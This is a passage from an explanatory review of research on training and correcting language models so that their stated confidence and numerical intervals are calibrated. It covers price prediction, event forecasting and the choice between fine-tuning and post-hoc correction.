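The range of confidence values a model states before training can also limit what it learns. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so it could rarely reward low confidence values. Fine-tuning the models first on examples with a wide range of confidence values improved the results of five training methods. A model that rarely gives wide intervals would probably have the same problem.

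### Training on prices and world events

Training can also make a model output numbers directly instead of writing them as text. Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, modified Mistral-7B, another small open model, to output 200 quantiles of a product's price. The training penalty depends on the quantile. For the 95th percentile, the penalty for a bound that is too low is 19 times as large as for one that is too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is lowest when 5% of prices lie above the bound.

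The model's distributions were reportedly better calibrated than those from the other methods compared. On Amazon product prices, its median was also more accurate than the answer from a version trained to give a single number, with an average error of 16.9% versus 20.8%. But the model learned from 500,000 products with known prices, and few people who need an expert's estimate have nearly that much data.

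Forecasting is closer to expert elicitation, since each question is different. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. The model outputs a distribution for when the event will happen, built from several scenarios, and the probability that it happens by the given date comes from that distribution. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward and left out the division by the standard deviation.

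The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the test, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. But the reward checks each distribution at only one date, so this result doesn't show that the model's intervals for the date of an event are calibrated.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how closely a model's random draws match a distribution named in the prompt. Training models on this task typically cut the error by a factor of two to four. A model trained this way can reproduce a stated spread more accurately, but it has not learned how wide a spread its own knowledge justifies.

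### Training or correction

According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adjusting forecasts afterwards with a separate model worked better than fine-tuning a model for forecasting. This is the most direct comparison, though it covers only yes-or-no events. The separate model reads text, so it can adjust the forecast for each question differently, unlike a single conformal margin.

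For numerical intervals, the results of Park and colleagues suggest using both training and correction. Correction can set the overall width, but a single factor can't widen the intervals specifically on questions where the model knows less. Training helped with this, because the spread of the answers then followed the size of the errors more closely than with the other training methods. That is probably why the same rescaling worked much better after training.

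*From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to get such a signal. The method trains a model to make numerical estimates while a second component, the critic, learns to predict how good each estimate will be. An analyst could replace the stated width in Hobor and colleagues' formula with the critic's prediction, so that estimates predicted to be poor get wider intervals.

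Correction works on any model, including commercial ones whose weights are secret, and needs tens or hundreds of known answers instead of thousands. Training on the scores used in interval benchmarks has barely begun. Qin and Andriushchenko propose their log interval score as a reward but have not tried it. Thinking Machines reports that Mantic is training models on numerical questions, but gives no results.
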